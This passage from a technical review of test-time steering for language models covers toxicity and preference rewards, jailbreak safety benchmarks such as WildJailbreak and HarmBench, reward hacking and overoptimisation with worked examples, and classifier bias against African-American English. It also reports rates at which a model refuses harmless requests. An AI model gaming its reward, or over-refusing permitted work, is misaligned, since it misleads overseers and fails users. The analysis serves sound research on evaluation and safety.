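Repeating the experiment with new random seeds doesn't solve the problem. Dang and colleagues report the spread over three seeds, which captures random variation in generation but not the effect of which prompts were chosen. Comparing two methods on the same openings helps more, because an easy opening helps both and part of its effect cancels out. Papers could report the difference for each opening. If two methods were equally good, there would be only about a 3.5% chance that one or the other would win on at least 12 of the 15 openings.

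A better design would use 300 different openings with one continuation each, which requires the same amount of generation. The older toxicity tests on left-to-right models used 10,000 prompts.

### Producing toxic text and avoiding it

Most of these experiments reward toxic text, although developers usually want to prevent it. Rewarding non-toxic text instead leaves almost no room for measurable improvement on the usual 15 openings, because more than 99% of MDLM's unsteered texts are already non-toxic. Lee and colleagues therefore switched to highly toxic prompts for their detoxification test.

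Even on such prompts, avoiding toxicity may be a much easier search than producing it is on the usual openings. If half the continuations of a prompt are toxic, best-of-4 fails only when all four are, which happens 6% of the time. If 90% are toxic, best-of-16 still fails only 19% of the time. The two searches would be equally hard for best-of-n only if more than 99% of the prompt's continuations were toxic.

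Avoiding bad behaviour has to meet a stricter standard than eliciting it. Someone looking for examples of bad behaviour can ignore the failures, so a 50% success rate is enough. But a service that writes a million texts a day with a toxicity rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 toxic ones. A test with 300 texts can't establish a rate that low. Even if none of them is toxic, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, and the uncertainty is wider still when texts share a prompt.

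There is little evidence on whether one skill predicts the other. Lee and colleagues' IterRef did well at both on LLaDA, but that is one method tested on two sets of 15 prompts. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) found that their method, TSA, worked in only one direction. TSA makes small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt. It tries several random changes, measures how each affects a harmfulness score, and uses those measurements to adjust the representation so that the score falls.

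For four of the five chat models tested, TSA removed every response that the scorer had flagged as harmful. Earlier experiments tried steering in the opposite direction, but the outputs did not become meaningfully harmful. The TSA paper suggests that after safety training, most nearby versions of a prompt still lead to refusals, so small random changes don't show the search which way to move. A base model such as MDLM has had no safety training, so results from steering it toward toxicity may not apply to chat models.

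The definition of harm also varies. Saglam and Kalogerias use OpenAI's moderation service and count a response as safe only if its score is low in all 13 categories. The ParaDetox classifier was trained to recognise offensive comments, so its scores are weak evidence about harms such as a polite explanation of how to commit a crime.

### Preference rewards and safety benchmarks

Other recent work on test-time steering uses reward models trained on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. These scores cover more of what users want from a chatbot than tone or grammar does. But they have no natural threshold for an acceptable response, so researchers compare average scores or use another language model to judge which response is better.

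In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 test prompts from collections of human preferences. Their method, AISP, adds random noise to the numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, then shifts the noise towards the values that produced high-scoring responses. They compared it with best-of-1,024 on three base models, two reward models and two datasets, using the same number of responses for both methods.

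AISP got a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-n in all 12 combinations. GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of responses in each combination. It chose AISP's response more often in nine combinations, best-of-n's more often in one, and each equally often in two. The method with the higher average reward therefore usually did better in GPT-4's comparisons, but not always. The ranking of two other methods, ARGS and RE-Control, varied by combination, with ARGS getting the higher reward in three and RE-Control in nine.

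*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) steers larger diffusion models with the gradients of preference reward models. Two of the methods it compares fill the blanks in a draft differently before scoring it. For each blank, Expectation gives the reward model a blend of the likely words, while APS gives it one sampled word.

On prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, APS got a higher reward than Expectation at a sampling temperature of 0.1 (2.95 against 2.19), but a lower one at 0.7 (3.62 against 3.95), where samples are more varied. Best-of-4 got only 0.18 at the low temperature but 2.99 at the high one, probably because four responses sampled at low temperature are nearly identical and leave little to choose from. With another base model, changing the reward model also reversed the order of APS and Expectation.

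Tejaswi and colleagues use a separate language model, LMUnit, as an outside judge. On a second set of prompts at the higher temperature, their method got a reward of 5.70, compared with 5.11 for best-of-n, but LMUnit scored the two almost the same, at 4.04 and 4.02. Their method's advantage would have looked much clearer from the reward scores alone.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) ranks reward models, not steering methods. Reward models that do well on it also tend to select better responses in best-of-n, with a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for code and mathematics. For individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found much weaker rank correlations with best-of-n results, from 0.09 to 0.26 across three benchmarks. A good benchmark score can help someone choose a reward, but it doesn't show that nested SMC beats FK steering.

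Safety benchmarks also give conflicting results. Saglam and Kalogerias compared TSA with three other defences on Llama 3.1 8B. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, for instance as role-play, while HarmBench contains direct ones. The table shows how many prompts led to responses that the moderation service flagged.

| Defence | WildJailbreak, of 2,000 | HarmBench, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
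| None | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 22 |
| RESTA | 199 | 25 |
| TSA | 0 | 0 |

AdaSteer removed 61% of the flagged responses on WildJailbreak but none on HarmBench. The HarmBench counts are too small to show that AdaSteer did harm, though a 61% reduction would have left about seven flagged responses. TSA's counts of zero call for some caution because TSA steers by the same score used to flag responses.

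### Do rankings carry over?

No published study appears to have tested the same steering methods on both the three classifier rewards and a set of preference rewards or safety benchmarks. It is therefore unknown whether a method that does best on toxicity would also do best on helpfulness. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues leave open how far their gains transfer to other models and domains, and propose testing on HarmBench, truthfulness and instruction-following next.

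The closest evidence on whether results on these targets carry over to other tasks is mixed. Saglam and Kalogerias' approach first reduced profanity in base models and later worked on harmful requests to chat models, so at least one method has transferred. But this doesn't show that a method's ranking against other methods transfers too. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, FK steering did better than PG-DLM on the classifier rewards at small budgets, but PG-DLM did better on arithmetic. They used a single steered pass on the classifier rewards and more than one on arithmetic, so the reversal may reflect the settings as much as the task.

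The toxicity ranking in particular may also transfer poorly to preference rewards, because its large gaps between methods come from the rarity of toxic text. With preference rewards, the goal is usually a response that is better than average, and such responses are common. By the reward model's own scores, the best of four responses beats a fifth independent one 80% of the time. A sampler's ability to find rare candidates may therefore matter little, and the acceptability and sentiment results at small budgets are probably a better guide to how methods will compare on preference rewards.

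## Does a higher score mean better text?

Steering with a classifier favours text that has the wanted property, but also text that the classifier scores highly by mistake. Weak steering usually improves the text. If the wrongly scored texts get the highest scores, stronger steering eventually produces more of them than of texts that have the property, and the text gets worse while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

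### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose someone wants praise from a model that writes praise in one text out of ten, a string of repeated adjectives in one out of a thousand, and neutral text the rest of the time. A sentiment classifier scores praise at 0.90 and neutral text at 0.30, but wrongly scores the repeated adjectives at 0.99. Best-of-n returns repeated adjectives whenever the n texts include them, and returns neutral text only when all n texts are neutral.

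| n | Average score | Praise | Repeated adjectives | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0.79 | 80.2% | 1.6% | 18.2% |
| 64 | 0.90 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.92 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 35.9% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The share of praise peaks at about 95% when n is 44, but the average score does not show this turning point. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly help either, because 1,000 test texts would contain about one string of adjectives. Repeated adjectives replace praise at larger n only because the classifier scores them higher. If it gave them 0.85, best-of-n would return them only when the batch contained no praise, which almost never happens with large n.

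The tilted distribution has the same weakness. With the score as the reward and a steering strength of 10, 95.5% of the texts are praise and 2.3% are repeated adjectives. At a strength of about 51 the two are equally common, and above that repeated adjectives are more common. Ou and colleagues present SMC as a way to avoid overoptimisation, because with enough particles it samples from the tilted distribution. This keeps the sampler from optimising the reward further than intended, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the tilted distribution itself makes likely.

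Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised outputs harder for a smaller model's score, the large model's score for those outputs first rose and then fell.

More recently, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, cite three papers from 2025 for the claim that selecting from large pools of candidates often makes reward hacking worse. Their own results include a case where a fairly large pool still helped. They ran best-of-64 on Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model trained on human preferences, and every outside measure improved:

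| Measure | Unsteered | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers when an attacker supplies the opening words | 54.0% | 34.3% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Helpfulness, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 44.1% | 52.5% |

None of these figures came from the reward model, so selecting by its scores still helped more than its mistakes hurt. The SEA method, which uses the reward model's gradients to change the token scores directly, scored 7.34 for helpfulness, below the unsteered model. Lin and Zhang note that its output is often incoherent. The point where steering starts to do harm therefore depends on the method as well as the reward.

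### What the limit on best-of-n limits

Best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. It can only return a text it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given text in n attempts is at most n times its base probability. In the example, the probability of repeated adjectives can't exceed 6.4% at n = 64, and it reaches 6.2%.

The KL divergence from the base model has a limit too. Suppose no two texts have the same score, and let u be the share of the base model's texts that a given text outscores. Best-of-n makes that text n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the texts that best-of-n returns gives

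log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.64 at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Ties between texts lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for any classifier, however bad.

A small divergence is only weak reassurance, however, because it is an average over all texts. Bounding it limits how much the output as a whole can change, but still allows a rare failure to become common. For example, raising the share of texts with repeated adjectives from 0.1% to 6.2%, without changing the relative probabilities of the other texts, would require a divergence of only about 0.2 nats.

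*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that low average loss can similarly hide failures. Loss is the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to existing text. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a document of L tokens by at most −(log ε)/L. For ε = 0.01 and L = 100, the increase is at most 0.046, about 2% of their model's loss of 2.40. A filter could therefore remove 99% of the texts on some subject and hardly affect the loss.

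The limit of n doesn't apply to samplers that select repeatedly during generation. In Ou and colleagues' toxicity test, best-of-8 raised the toxicity rate almost exactly eightfold, while SMC with eight particles and base-model proposals raised it 33-fold. Repeated selection can amplify a classifier's mistakes just as strongly.

### Two classifiers on the same text

Three of the diffusion papers checked toxicity with a held-out classifier, all using the same one. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier labelled toxic when MDLM was steered towards toxicity.

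| Experiment | Method | Steering classifier | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Unsteered | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| | Best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| | FK steering, 4 particles, 4 drafts | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| | FK steering, 4 particles, 16 drafts | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| | FK steering, 8 particles, 4 drafts | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| | FK steering, 8 particles, 16 drafts | 64.7% | 51.7% |
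| Ou and colleagues | Unsteered | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| | Best-of-8 | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| | 8 particles, base-model proposals | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| | 8 particles, gradient proposals | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| | 8 particles, learned proposals | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Yadala Chanchu and colleagues | Ordinary SMC, 8 particles | 57% | 48% |
| | Nested SMC, 8 particles, 8 candidates | 70% | 56% |
| | Fully adapted nested SMC, same size | 68% | 60% |

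Most of the toxicity seems to be more than a quirk of the steering classifier, because steering also raised the held-out rate steeply.

The later gains are less convincing. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, each step from best-of-8 to the strongest run raised the steering rate by 11 to 19 points, while the held-out rate rose by 18.2 points at the first step, then by 11.2, 8.1 and 3.4. All these texts continue the same 15 openings, so any single step could be partly due to chance, but overoptimisation would produce this pattern.

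The rates are not directly comparable, because the held-out classifier labels about six times as many unsteered texts toxic. A higher held-out rate under weak steering therefore doesn't rule out false positives, since the two classifiers may be flagging different texts. A lower held-out rate is more informative, because the gap gives the minimum share of texts that only the steering classifier flagged. In FK steering's strongest run the gap is 13 points, so at least a fifth of the texts the steering classifier flagged were toxic by that classifier alone. The minimum is 9% for Ou and colleagues' gradient proposals and 20% for nested SMC. The actual disagreement is larger if the held-out classifier also flagged texts that the steering classifier passed. Counting how often both classifiers flag the same text would give the exact figure without generating new texts.

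Some of that disagreement could come from different definitions of toxicity, for instance whether it includes swearing that insults nobody. Some could also arise because the classifiers score different text. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compute the reward on a fixed stretch of the continuation, but apply the held-out classifier to the prompt and continuation together, which could dilute a toxic phrase. This may be why the held-out toxicity rate is lower than the reward classifier's even for ordinary SMC with four particles (19% against 25%).

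Their results also include a possible sign of too much search. With eight particles, they increased the number of candidates per particle from 16 to 32. For fully adapted nested SMC, the steering rate fell from 74% to 71%, while the held-out rate fell from 66% to 51%. For nested SMC, the steering rate fell from 71% to 70% and the held-out rate from 62% to 55%. With so few prompts, chance could explain much of this, but the steering rate alone would have given almost no sign of the drop in the held-out rate.

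Yadala Chanchu and colleagues suggest that the fully adapted version is less affected by the reward model's quirks. With four particles, eight candidates and four drafts, the fully adapted version had a held-out rate of 39% and nested SMC had 31%, though their steering rates were nearly equal. But the gap shrank to three points with 16 drafts, and with eight particles and 16 drafts both had a steering rate of 74% and a held-out rate of 59%.

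Text can also satisfy two classifiers without being good, as a text that repeats one insult would. Ou and colleagues' learned proposals satisfied both classifiers almost every time, but their output had the least varied wording and the highest perplexity of the eight-particle methods.

The two classifiers are not fully independent. Both are versions of RoBERTa, and Dementieva, Moskovskiy and Panchenko worked on the research behind both. The steering classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comments. Singhal and colleagues describe the held-out classifier's training data as a multilingual mixture of toxicity datasets, so it may include Jigsaw's comments too. If it does, the classifiers share some labels and probably some mistakes, and the gaps in the table understate the problem. Three papers use this same pair, so a mistake common to both classifiers would go unnoticed in all three.

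### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues compared classifier scores with human judgement after detoxifying a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They removed toxic documents from the training data, steered with PPLM, or filtered the output at test time. The filter generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring one, so it worked much like best-of-4.

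As scored by Perspective, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 on non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 5% with the output filter and to 1% with all three methods combined. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements in the score meant anything at that level, so they used human raters.

They prepared 300 continuations for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The raters also saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. High scores had become rare, so the team included more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.48, close to the 0.45 in the original Wikipedia study.

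On average, human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, so detoxification worked. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied. This mismatch grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false positives, many of which simply mentioned an identity group.

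This can happen even if detoxification never creates a new false positive. Suppose Perspective flags 60 texts in 1,000, of which 50 are toxic and 10 are false alarms. If detoxification removes 90% of the toxic texts but only 30% of the false alarms, five toxic texts and seven false alarms remain. The text is much safer, but most of the remaining flags are wrong, so a method that lowers the score further will mostly remove harmless text.

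The raters found little loss in writing quality. Their ratings for comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt differed from those for the original model's text by at most 1%, and for grammaticality by at most 4%.

Welbl and colleagues also noticed that cutting a text after a fixed number of tokens can split a word and leave "ass" at the end, which a classifier may score as toxic. Steering towards toxicity on the first 50 tokens could reward these split words. For the human ratings, the team used longer texts and removed unfinished sentences, and they found that people and classifiers tended to agree more on longer texts.

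Human comparisons in Liu and colleagues' DExperts study also broadly support the automatic scores. Three raters judged each of 960 comparisons for toxicity, and they rated DExperts less toxic than each rival more often than they rated it more toxic. For sentiment, raters judged DExperts better at giving positive prompts a negative continuation than GPT-2, PPLM and two other methods in 62% to 78% of comparisons.

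In a more recent human check, Braun and colleagues counted contradictions in summaries steered for sentiment and found a harm that sentiment scores can't measure. None of these studies covers the diffusion experiments, which deliberately generated toxic text. The problem may be worse there, because searching for high toxicity scores selects for false positives, whereas detoxification only leaves them behind. Having three people rate each of 300 texts from FK steering's strongest run would take 900 judgements and show how many of the disputed texts human readers find toxic.

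### When one tool labels the data and grades the result

A classifier's mistakes are harder to detect when the same classifier filters the training data and scores the model's output. Suppose it scores friendly swearing as toxic. Filtering removes such conversations from the data, and a model trained on the rest gets a better toxicity score for never writing them. The experiment doesn't measure what the model has lost. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and argue that it affects much of the research built on Perspective.

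They are wrong to say that DExperts was trained on labels from Perspective. Liu and colleagues trained its toxicity models on comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition, and used Perspective to score the output. Perspective also comes from Jigsaw, so the training labels and the scores share a broad standard of toxicity.

The criticism does apply to one of that study's baselines. DAPT continued GPT-2's training on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic, and Perspective then scored the model's output. Despite any advantage this gave, DAPT did worse than DExperts with large experts, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.428 compared with 0.314.

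The sentiment half of the study is more circular. A single classifier sorted the test prompts into positive, neutral and negative, selected the most positive and most negative web documents for training DAPT, and scored every method. DAPT again scored lower than DExperts, with 77% positive text from neutral prompts compared with 94%. The circularity probably inflated DAPT's score, which would make the case for DExperts stronger than it looks from these figures.

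Welbl and colleagues were more careful at test time, filtering the output with their own BERT classifier to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading. But they used Perspective to filter the training data, because it was the closest match to the evaluation. The BERT classifier was not wholly independent of Perspective either, because it was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset labelled by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

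The most circular way to evaluate steering is to score the output with the same classifier that steered it. This score fairly tests whether the sampler can raise the score it was given, but it can't detect the classifier's mistakes.

### Ways to limit reward hacking

The simplest remedy is to stop earlier, with a smaller n or a lower steering strength. In the example with repeated adjectives, sampling 64 texts gives a better result than sampling 256 and takes a quarter of the computation. The best stopping point depends on how often the classifier makes its worst mistakes, so someone has to rate texts at several settings to find it. Stopping too early is also a problem, since 18% of the output is still neutral at n = 16.

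Hedged selection keeps a large pool but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring candidate. One version picks a candidate at random, weighting each one by the tilted distribution's exponential factor. In the example, with a steering strength of 10 and 1,024 candidates, repeated adjectives make up about 2% of the output, compared with 64% from always choosing the highest-scoring candidate. With a small pool, though, hedging sometimes returns neutral text when praise was available. FK steering's text experiments return the highest-scoring final particle, so they lack hedging's protection against repeated adjectives.

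Pessimistic selection scores each text with several classifiers and uses the lowest score. If a second classifier overrates only one in 20 of the strings of repeated adjectives that the first overrates, their share of the selected texts at n = 1,024 falls from 64% to 5%. The method works only to the extent that the classifiers make different mistakes, so combining two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels may help little. Once the held-out toxicity classifier becomes part of the reward, it is also no longer an independent check, and researchers need a third classifier to evaluate the text.

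Combining rewards can exclude faults that a single reward misses. A penalty for repetition would remove the strings of adjectives in the example, and a fluency reward might have helped Ou and colleagues' learned proposals. Multiplying the scores, as Krishna and colleagues do for style transfer, stops a high score on one reward from offsetting a near-zero score on another. But each added reward has its own errors, and someone must decide how much it counts. A system can also optimise a combined score, as some did in the Russian detoxification competition.

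Another approach is to avoid giving the reward model kinds of input it wasn't trained on. Gradient methods sometimes give it a blend of several words in place of a real one, and Tejaswi and colleagues assume that its scores become less reliable as the blend moves away from any actual word. Their method, EntRGi, therefore mixes in a sampled word, which gets more weight when the base model is less certain how to fill the blank. This correction is strong only when many words are plausible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, if the base model is split evenly between two words, the sampled word gets a weight of only about 6%, so the reward model still receives something close to the midpoint between them.

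Lin and Zhang instead use the reward less often. When the base model is uncertain about the next token, their method, GGRO, uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token to insert. It then generates several continuations and keeps the one with the highest reward. They report that this resists reward hacking better than methods that rely on heavy sampling. GGRO can still choose text that the reward model overrates, because it still selects by reward, but it has fewer opportunities to do so.

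Held-out checks require little computation, because the second classifier only has to score finished texts. They lose value if researchers use them to choose settings. Someone who tries 20 settings and reports the one with the best held-out score is also selecting for that classifier's mistakes. Choosing the settings with one classifier and reporting the results from another is safer.

Human ratings are the most direct check, and Welbl and colleagues' sampling method gets more information from the same number of ratings. If only 1% of texts score above 0.75, a random sample of 300 contains about three, too few to tell whether high scores mean anything. Their method solves this by rating extra texts from the top of the scale and weighting the results. Toxicity ratings cost money and also expose raters to toxic text. The raters in their study had about an hour of training, including a module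 on wellbeing, and could opt out of the task, which some did.

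## Whose language do these rewards penalise?

Some mistakes that steering amplifies affect particular groups more than others. If a toxicity classifier has learned to associate a dialect, or a word such as "gay", with abuse, it gives harmless text that uses them a low reward, and steering then makes such text rarer.

African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar. Many but not all African Americans use it, and so do some other people. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second a score of 0.06. Suppose a base model is equally likely to write either sentence, and the reward is one minus the toxicity score.

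| Sentence | Base probability | Reward | Tilted probability, strength 5 | Tilted probability, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw him yesterday | 50% | 0.94 | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| I saw his ass yesterday | 50% | 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.01% |

Much smaller errors matter too. At strength 10, a difference of 0.1 in reward between two equally likely sentences lowers the share of the lower-scoring one from 50% to 27%. In experiments that steer towards toxic text, the same error raises that sentence's share, and harmless AAE counts as a success.

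### How classifiers learn the link

Jigsaw's own researchers found in 2017 that toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" (Dixon, Li and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*). The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, then nearly 60% of those containing the word were toxic. A classifier with so few harmless examples can reduce its training error by treating the word as a sign of abuse.

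The labels themselves may be wrong for some dialects. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. One classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, meaning wording typical of white Americans. The other labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets and 4.5% of the White-aligned ones as abusive. These groups are approximate because a statistical model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. But in a separate collection where users had reported their own race, tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely as those by white users to be labelled offensive. That comparison assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

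To see whether raters were responsible for the bias, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether tweets could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1. AAE tweets averaged 0.55 when workers saw only the text, and 0.44 when the instructions drew attention to the dialect or to the author's likely race. Some workers may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity with AAE affects the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

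Reclaimed slurs cause similar errors, because the same word can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Perspective scored text without information about who wrote it. The survey by Hartmann and colleagues reports that Perspective disproportionately flagged reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ+ content.

### What detoxification did to older models

The clearest evidence that these errors carry over into generated text comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten outputs. All four relied on comments labelled for Jigsaw.

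The first test measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets, to see whether steering had made the models less likely to write like different groups of people. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on the same tweets rewritten in White-aligned English. Strong GeDi steering increased that ratio to almost 400. A few words that steering makes nearly impossible can dominate such figures, so human ratings are easier to interpret.

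Crowd workers compared detoxified and ordinary GPT-2 continuations of 50 openings in African American English (AAE) and 50 in White-aligned English. All four detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were consistently lower in quality for AAE openings. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more relevant than the ordinary one only half as often for AAE openings as for White-aligned ones. The filter, a form of best-of-10, also tended to change the subject after AAE openings. Part of the loss in quality probably arose because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets.

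Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered the training data of their 1.4-billion-parameter model. Before filtering, the model's loss was almost identical on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss more for actresses, creating a gap. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. AAE tweets already had a higher loss than White-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the existing gap.

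The output filter raised the loss by similar amounts for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13, but this is weak evidence of fairness because average loss can hide what a filter removes.

Perspective's scores also showed a gap between dialects that human raters' scores did not. After the strongest data filtering, 22% of AAE openings and 14% of White-aligned ones led the model to write at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per group. Identity terms also produced false alarms. Of the same model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

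### Do newer models repeat the effect?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' test with a newer steering method. The diffusion experiments used short openings that give no information about dialect. Related evidence on newer models is mixed.

The base models still assign higher probability to standard English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the same reasoning problems in AAE and standard American English. All nine had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, or about 75% higher perplexity. Because the tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probabilities by a reward term, AAE text remains less likely even if the reward is fair.

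Reward models trained on human preferences are less consistent. For *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used translation rules to turn 1,843 standard-English examples into AAE and scored both versions with 17 reward models. All 17 preferred standard English, and their accuracy in picking the better response fell by an average of four percentage points on the AAE versions. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models preferred AAE, six preferred standard English and two had no clear preference. Neither test is conclusive, because the translated examples may contain unnatural AAE, and the pairs written by people were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

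Yang used ten reward models to score the same problems and answers in standard English and African American English (AAE). Eight scored the dialects differently, but the effects were small and their direction changed with the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English for algorithm problems and to AAE for planning problems.

Safety training doesn't necessarily make models treat AAE worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on AAE prompts. The uncensored version was almost as accurate, but its answers scored 11% higher for reading ease, which the paper interprets as a stronger tendency to adjust style to the user's dialect.

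*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes a test that gives a model the first part of a text in African American English (AAE) and compares the perplexity of an AAE continuation with that of its standard-English equivalent. Running this test with and without a toxicity reward could help fill the gap in evidence on steering, because it would show whether steering makes the model less likely to continue in AAE.

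### Sentiment rewards and names

Researchers can test a sentiment classifier for bias by changing only one name or identity term in a sentence, so that any change in the score must come from that word. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, did this with tweets, using names associated with different countries. They tested widely used tweet classifiers for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language, and all of them showed biases related to the language spoken in a country. Certain country names changed hate-speech detection by up to 23% and predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%. These figures don't measure how much a sentiment reward would change.

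Even a small difference in sentiment score could affect what a steered model writes about. Suppose two sentences differ only in the country they mention and are equally likely under the base model, but the classifier gives one a 0.80 probability of being positive and the other 0.75. At strength 10, the first gets 62% of their combined probability. The model would mention that country more often without becoming any more cheerful. Xu and colleagues warn of the same effect for race, citing Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study of gender and race bias in 200 sentiment systems.

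### Acceptability depends on the variety of English

Whether a sentence is acceptable depends on the variety of English. AAE speakers can leave out "is" in "She working today", while the standard variety requires it. Each CoLA label reflects the variety the linguist was describing, which is one reason the student panel disagreed with some of them. A classifier trained on these labels will probably treat a missing "is" as a mistake, so steering with it would replace AAE grammar with standard grammar.

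Krishna and colleagues found a lower acceptance rate for human-written references in the task involving Shakespeare's English, an indirect sign that the variety of English matters. The steering papers don't report acceptability scores separately for dialects or second-language writing, so the size of any penalty in their experiments is unknown. It would be easy to measure for dialects, because the paired texts Yang used already cover AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. A fair classifier would accept both versions of a sentence about equally often.

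CoLA's definition of acceptability relies on native speakers, so a missing article in a second-language learner's writing is a real error by that standard. A learner who wants a polished letter may welcome the correction, but a novelist writing dialogue for a character who is learning English would not.

### Remedies and their limits

Better-balanced training data helps reduce toxicity classifiers' bias against identity terms. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that used these terms harmlessly, then tested the classifier on template sentences such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". Differences in false-positive rates between identity terms shrank by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages didn't help. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. But most of the differences remained, and extra examples of a word can't correct labels from raters who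 misread a dialect.

Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to consider who is speaking, who is being addressed and what came before. This would help to separate a reclaimed slur from an attack, but it would also require more personal data about people whom a privacy breach could seriously harm. For generated text, the speaker is harder to define. Welbl and colleagues argue that because a language model has no identity, it can't safely use reclaimed terms even where members of a group can, though they accept exceptions for some applications. Fiction may be one, since the speaker is then a character.

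Scores could also reflect disagreement among raters. Xu and colleagues removed many disputed comments by dropping those that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. Keeping such comments and training on the share of raters who object would preserve how much raters disagree, but not which raters object. Suppose ten raters judge a greeting in AAE, which only two of them speak. If six of the other eight object, the score is 0.6, even though both AAE speakers understand the greeting and find it harmless. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend recording how judgements differ between groups of raters instead of averaging them.

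Another option is to fit the reward to each user. In a bachelor's thesis, *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Detoxify's scores for six categories, including profanity, insults and identity attacks. Each user's past ratings of chatbot responses determined how much each category counted. One version also penalised only words that raised the text's score in a category above the median for responses the user had accepted.

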